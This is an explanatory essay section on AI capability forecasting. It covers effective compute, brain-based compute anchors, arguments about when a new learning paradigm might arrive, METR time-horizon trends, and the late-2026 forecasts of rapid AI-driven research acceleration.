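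If the theory is right, humans and squirrels can have similar learning systems and still learn very different things, because humans find faces and voices rewarding and squirrels find acorns rewarding. The theory would also connect several explanations of the data gap, because genes that make faces interesting are part of an infant's evolved starting point and change both its training signal and the data it collects. But Marblestone's claim that learning rules are the better-understood part applies to AI. The brain's learning rule is still uncertain too, as the dispute over backpropagation shows.

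### What a shared rule would settle

Proof that the brain does gradient descent would settle only one of the four tests of sameness, the formula test, and only if synapses followed the gradient itself rather than a loosely similar direction. Someone would still have to specify which loss the gradient belonged to. If different brain regions learn from different signals, as Byrnes suggests, the brain as a whole may have no single loss.

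Even if the brain uses stochastic gradient descent, the map test would remain open. Stochastic gradient descent can imitate any efficient learner in a suitable network, so knowing that the brain uses it would not reveal what a person will learn from a given experience. The work by Feng and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Children tended to learn words earlier if the models found them easier to predict, but the models trained on children's speech learned much less from it than children do.

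On the results test, the answer depends on the task. Models trained on a child's quantity of text do well on grammar and badly on questions, and a shared update rule would explain neither result. On the growth test, two gradient learners can improve at very different rates, as the LSTM and the transformer did. Comparing people with them would require a curve showing how people's abilities grow with the amount of language they receive. An estimate of the words heard by age 20 gives at most one point on that curve.

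## What forecasts assume when they treat learning methods as interchangeable

Forecasters of AI capability mostly have records of one learning paradigm, the large language model. A learning paradigm is a family of systems that share a typical architecture, training signal and source of data. To predict when AI will reach a new ability, forecasters have to extend those records to systems that may learn differently, usually by converting the differences between learners into amounts of computation.

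### Effective compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training computation

If a new method needs a fifth of the old method's computation for the same result, training it with 10²⁴ operations counts as 5 × 10²⁴ operations of effective compute. A forecaster can then estimate how much effective compute an ability requires and when larger budgets and better methods will together supply it.

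The calculation goes wrong if the gain changes with the amount of compute. Suppose an experiment at 10²⁰ operations finds a gain of 2 for a new method, and the forecaster assumes the gain is constant when it actually doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute.

| Training budget (operations) | True gain | Forecaster's effective compute | True effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
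| 10²² | 4 | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ | 8 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

If an ability requires 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, the new method reaches it with a budget of 10²⁶ operations, but the forecaster expects to need 8 × 10²⁶. If budgets double every year, the forecast is three years too late. If the gain shrinks as models grow, the forecast is too early. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Muon's advantage over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times as models grew, so a forecaster who had tested only small models would have overestimated its advantage in large ones.

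The change from LSTMs to transformers shows how large the error can be. Epoch AI used Gundlach and colleagues' curves to calculate a 6.3-fold gain at 10¹⁵ operations, a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ and, by extrapolation, a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³. A forecaster who assumed the 6.3-fold gain still held at 10²³ would have underestimated it by a factor of more than 3,000. The extrapolated figure is uncertain, but even the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for fewer operations is over 500 times the gain at 10¹⁵.

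Forecasters also need to know how fast the gain grows, and the evidence is poor. Published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over three years, effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the best guess, 8-fold at the low end of the interval and 125,000-fold at the high end.

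Some measured gains are also of little use for predicting new abilities. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction in computation, but it required BERT to exist first and applied only to abilities BERT already had.

Even an accurate estimate of a gain applies only to the measure used to produce it. Mamba was better than Pythia at predicting text but worse at looking up phone numbers, so the two models' relative effective compute depends on which ability a forecaster cares about.

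### Estimates from the brain

In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. Byrnes describes and criticises one of Cotra's estimates, the lifetime anchor, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). It starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ operations

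That much computation would train a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 24 trillion tokens, by the 6ND rule from the section on scaling. Cotra estimated the cost at about $10 million in 2019. Cotra then multiplied the amount of computation by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts and partly because many neural networks already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Cotra gave the whole anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, and gave most of the weight to estimates that based the size of the model on the brain but the amount of training on the behaviour of neural networks.

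Cotra distrusted the lifetime anchor for two main reasons. It did not seem to fit the evidence on how large neural networks have to be and how much training they need. And if roughly 10²⁴ operations were enough, companies could already have afforded transformative AI, since DeepMind had used about 10²³ on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

Byrnes replies that both reasons depend on treating the brain like a present-day neural network. If the brain uses a fundamentally different learning algorithm, we have no reason to expect it to follow the same scaling laws for model size and data, and companies that could afford the computation would still have lacked the algorithm.

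Byrnes also argues that applying the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. On the hardware Byrnes assumes, 10¹⁵ operations per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Converting neurons to computer operations has therefore made the computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. Another factor of 1,000 would raise the power for one simulated brain to 200 megawatts. Byrnes thinks the factor should be well below 1, because engineers who understood an algorithm would not need to simulate neurons. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

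Cotra had explicitly rejected the premise of a fundamentally different algorithm, and Byrnes said he was adopting it for the sake of argument, so this does not refute Cotra. But the exchange shows a mismatch in the anchor. Today's language models train on tens of thousands of times more language than people hear, so a human lifetime is a poor guide to the data needs of future AI if it resembles them. The data needs of language models are likewise a poor guide if future AI learns like a brain. This is true even when both figures are calculated in the same unit.

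### How long a new paradigm would take

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that even if language models cannot become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, a new paradigm could arrive within a few years. He is responding to the many people who doubt that language models can become AGI and conclude that it must be far away because it needs a new paradigm.

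Alexander's numbers come from Lindy's Law, which holds that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. Suppose a paradigm is T years old, and that the present is a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within t years if that fraction is at least T/(T + t), so

chance of a successor within t years = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

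The transformer dates from 2017, so T = 9 and the chance of a successor within three years is 3/12, or 25 per cent. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so T = 16 and the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years. It reaches 50 per cent after 9 years for the transformer and 16 years for deep learning. Halving those times does not halve the chance, which for the transformer is still 33 per cent at four and a half years.

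The 25 per cent figure does not depend much on the form of the rule. If changes as large as the transformer arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28 per cent. The starting date matters far more. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and the reasoning models of 2024. The chance of a change as large as the perceptron would reach 25 per cent only after about 20 years, and the chance of one as large as reasoning models would reach it after eight months. A forecaster must therefore decide how different the missing learner is before using the rule.

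The list also shows how wide the rule's predictions are. In 1976, when the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, the rule would have given a 25 per cent chance that a successor would arrive by 1979. The next landmark on the list came in 2010. The rule would have given a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long, so the gap is consistent with the rule, but a single list of six landmarks chosen in hindsight cannot test it well.

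A more serious problem is that the rule gives the chance of any new paradigm, while the argument depends on one that leads to AGI. If only half of new paradigms would do so, the chance of such a paradigm within three years falls to about 12 per cent. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and later AI, to make discoveries come faster than the rule implies, which would raise that figure.

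A new idea also needs time to mature. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into building larger systems, which companies now have, so a new method could use them almost at once. In the 2021 post, Byrnes expected engineers to take longer to turn rough research code for a brain-like learner into a mature system. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet, the image classifier that made it popular in 2012, to a language model with a billion parameters. Since much of the hardware and expertise would carry over, Byrnes guessed three to six years for the new learner. Adding that to Alexander's three years gives a total of six to nine years.

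### Would a successor continue the same trend?

Alexander goes further and claims that a new paradigm would most likely start where language models stop improving, and that it would then progress at the same rate as they did. On this view, companies have no reason to risk a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had. A forecaster could then extend the language-model trend even after another method replaced language models.

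Part of this claim holds because companies adopt a new method for their best systems only when it does at least as well as the old one, so the best available performance does not fall when they switch. But this does not determine how fast performance improves afterwards. The transformer, for example, did not continue the LSTM's curve. Progress plotted over calendar time can still look smooth across such a change, but only if budgets and discoveries happen to combine in the right way.

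Companies are also investing in new architectures and learning methods while scaling still works. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched after leaving Meta, raised over $1 billion to build world models, systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, raised a similar sum for a company that will rely on reinforcement learning without human data. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

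This activity makes it more plausible that alternatives would be ready if language models stalled, but it also suggests that they might start well behind. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, compares current general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These models need far more data to improve, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text. A new paradigm can use the old one's data centres and still lack a suitable dataset.

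### A learner on a different curve

Byrnes expects the successor to language models to follow a completely different curve. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field, but that a learner that works like the human brain would. The brain itself is the evidence that this is possible, since humans invented farming, science and computers with the same basic brain design.

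Byrnes guesses that a brain-like learner with human-level ability would need only about one gaming graphics card to train and run, and would take 1,000 times less training computation than developers used for language models in 2022. PaLM, Google's largest model of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts his guess at roughly 10²¹. Cotra's lifetime anchor is centred on 10²⁷, several hundred thousand times more. Byrnes cites the different scaling laws of LSTMs and transformers as a precedent for a change in the scaling curve.

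The prediction about research effort is equally extreme. Byrnes expects that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work would take it to superintelligence, in at most about two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress based on language models, the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's reasoning depends on how the two learners acquire knowledge. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this also limits how far it can go. A brain-like learner would resemble AlphaZero, which started from nothing. AlphaZero's developers needed a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled player, but very little more to go beyond it.

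If this is right, the language-model trend can't be used to predict the new systems' arrival, since they would look useless beside existing chatbots until shortly before overtaking them. Byrnes therefore does not share Alexander's confidence in extrapolation and gives a wide range for when AGI will arrive, probably 5 to 25 years.

Some critics reply that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that the Riemann hypothesis had resisted proof despite a $1 million prize. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which counts against his prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programming library. If AI can solve such problems, it may well find the next paradigm too. Byrnes says this would not change the argument much, because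 the dangerous period would begin after the discovery.

Other critics point out that several recurrent architectures, including Mamba, perform about as well as transformers. They infer that most progress comes from scale and that no simple idea is missing. However, all of these models learn to predict text by gradient descent, and this shared training may limit them in the same way. Their similar performance is therefore good evidence about alternative language models but weak evidence about anything else.

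Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made an influential case for gradual progress. Applied here, his argument suggests that developers would use speed, copying and larger size to make a brain-like learner useful long before it matched a human. Everyone would then see the new paradigm improve. Byrnes replies that this would require some ingredient to improve slowly, and that none of the obvious candidates does.

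The training signal is one candidate. In Byrnes's own theory of the brain, evolved rewards play a large role, but nobody has worked out their details. A learner with the right cortex-like algorithm but the wrong rewards might not develop human abilities. Byrnes expects the thousands of existing neuroscience papers to help engineers fill in such details quickly. That may be true, but the brain is evidence only that a suitable combination of algorithm, rewards and experience exists. We can't infer from it how many person-years finding each part would take, and the figures for computation and research effort remain Byrnes's guesses.

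### When training moved towards reinforcement learning

The past few years provide a smaller test of whether trends continue when the way models learn changes. Developers used to devote nearly all their training computation to predicting text. Starting in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, they devoted a growing share to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models were still transformers and learned through gradients, but much of the training signal had changed.

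METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. Researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had models attempt them. For each model, they estimated how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

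According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, doubling about every seven months, and about tenfold a year by early 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The horizon had been about one hour in March 2025, so a forecaster who extended the seven-month doubling from there would have expected about seven hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but growth clearly did not continue at the old rate.

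Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate progress up to 2024, but not later growth, since the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

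The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

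It is harder to show that reinforcement learning caused the change, because computation, data and the software around the models all improved in the same period. The strongest evidence that it did is where the gains occurred. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks in a setting that recent training had not focused on. However, that test had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

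Models also did poorly on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of METR's November results (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap is not fixed. But one doubling time cannot describe both kinds of ability.

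In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam makes the broader objection that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's tests, and slower growth. OpenAI's figures support the claim about shorter horizons. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50 per cent horizon at a few hours at most.

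The claim about growth is less clear. OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison uses the length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, and covers only June to October. Real work can be much harder for agents than the test even if they improve at both at a similar rate.

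A change in the training signal can also give a temporary boost. Raising the share of computation spent on reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 per cent multiplies that part of training by 50 without enlarging the total budget, but developers can do this only once. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

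### The November 2026 forecasts

Progress at one company then sped up again without an obvious change of paradigm. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

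METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI for research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, writes that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

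The report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that this was a weakness. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to such an AI, and forecasters disagree about whether horizons should grow faster and faster as effective compute rises. The group therefore added another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

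In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than trade the AI for the best human team in the world. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

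The METR report was their main reason. They estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a speed-up to which even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a chance of less than 4 per cent. They then used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
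| Straight-line growth in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All of these methods assume that language models and their present training will keep improving at research for another year or so. Alexander's rule gives only a 10 per cent chance that a change as large as the transformer will replace them within a year, so the forecast does not depend on different paradigms being interchangeable. The rule gives a 33 per cent chance of a smaller change, the size of the move to reasoning models, which were about two years old. That move coincided with a large change in the trend.

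The forecast depends more on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to research taste, where models were weakest in METR's tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the group's change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz also questions why forecasters reacted so strongly to a few points on one graph when the companies had been describing similar progress for months.

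Getting from an automated AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything also requires assuming that better AI can keep improving its own software quickly. Forecasters express this as the return on research effort. If each doubling of effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each improvement can speed up the next even with a fixed supply of computers. Epoch AI notes that estimates of this return are very uncertain and fall on both sides of the threshold. If most past gains came from methods that help only in very large training runs, automated researchers might invent a better learning method and still have to wait for enough computation to benefit from it.

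The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened a forecast in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. This reasoning depends even more directly on the current training method. A computer can check answers in mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works, so much of AI development lacks the same training signal.

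In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Alexander's rule gives about a 60 per cent chance that a change as large as the transformer will come before 2040, so a forecast that distant can't rest only on extending the curves of today's models.
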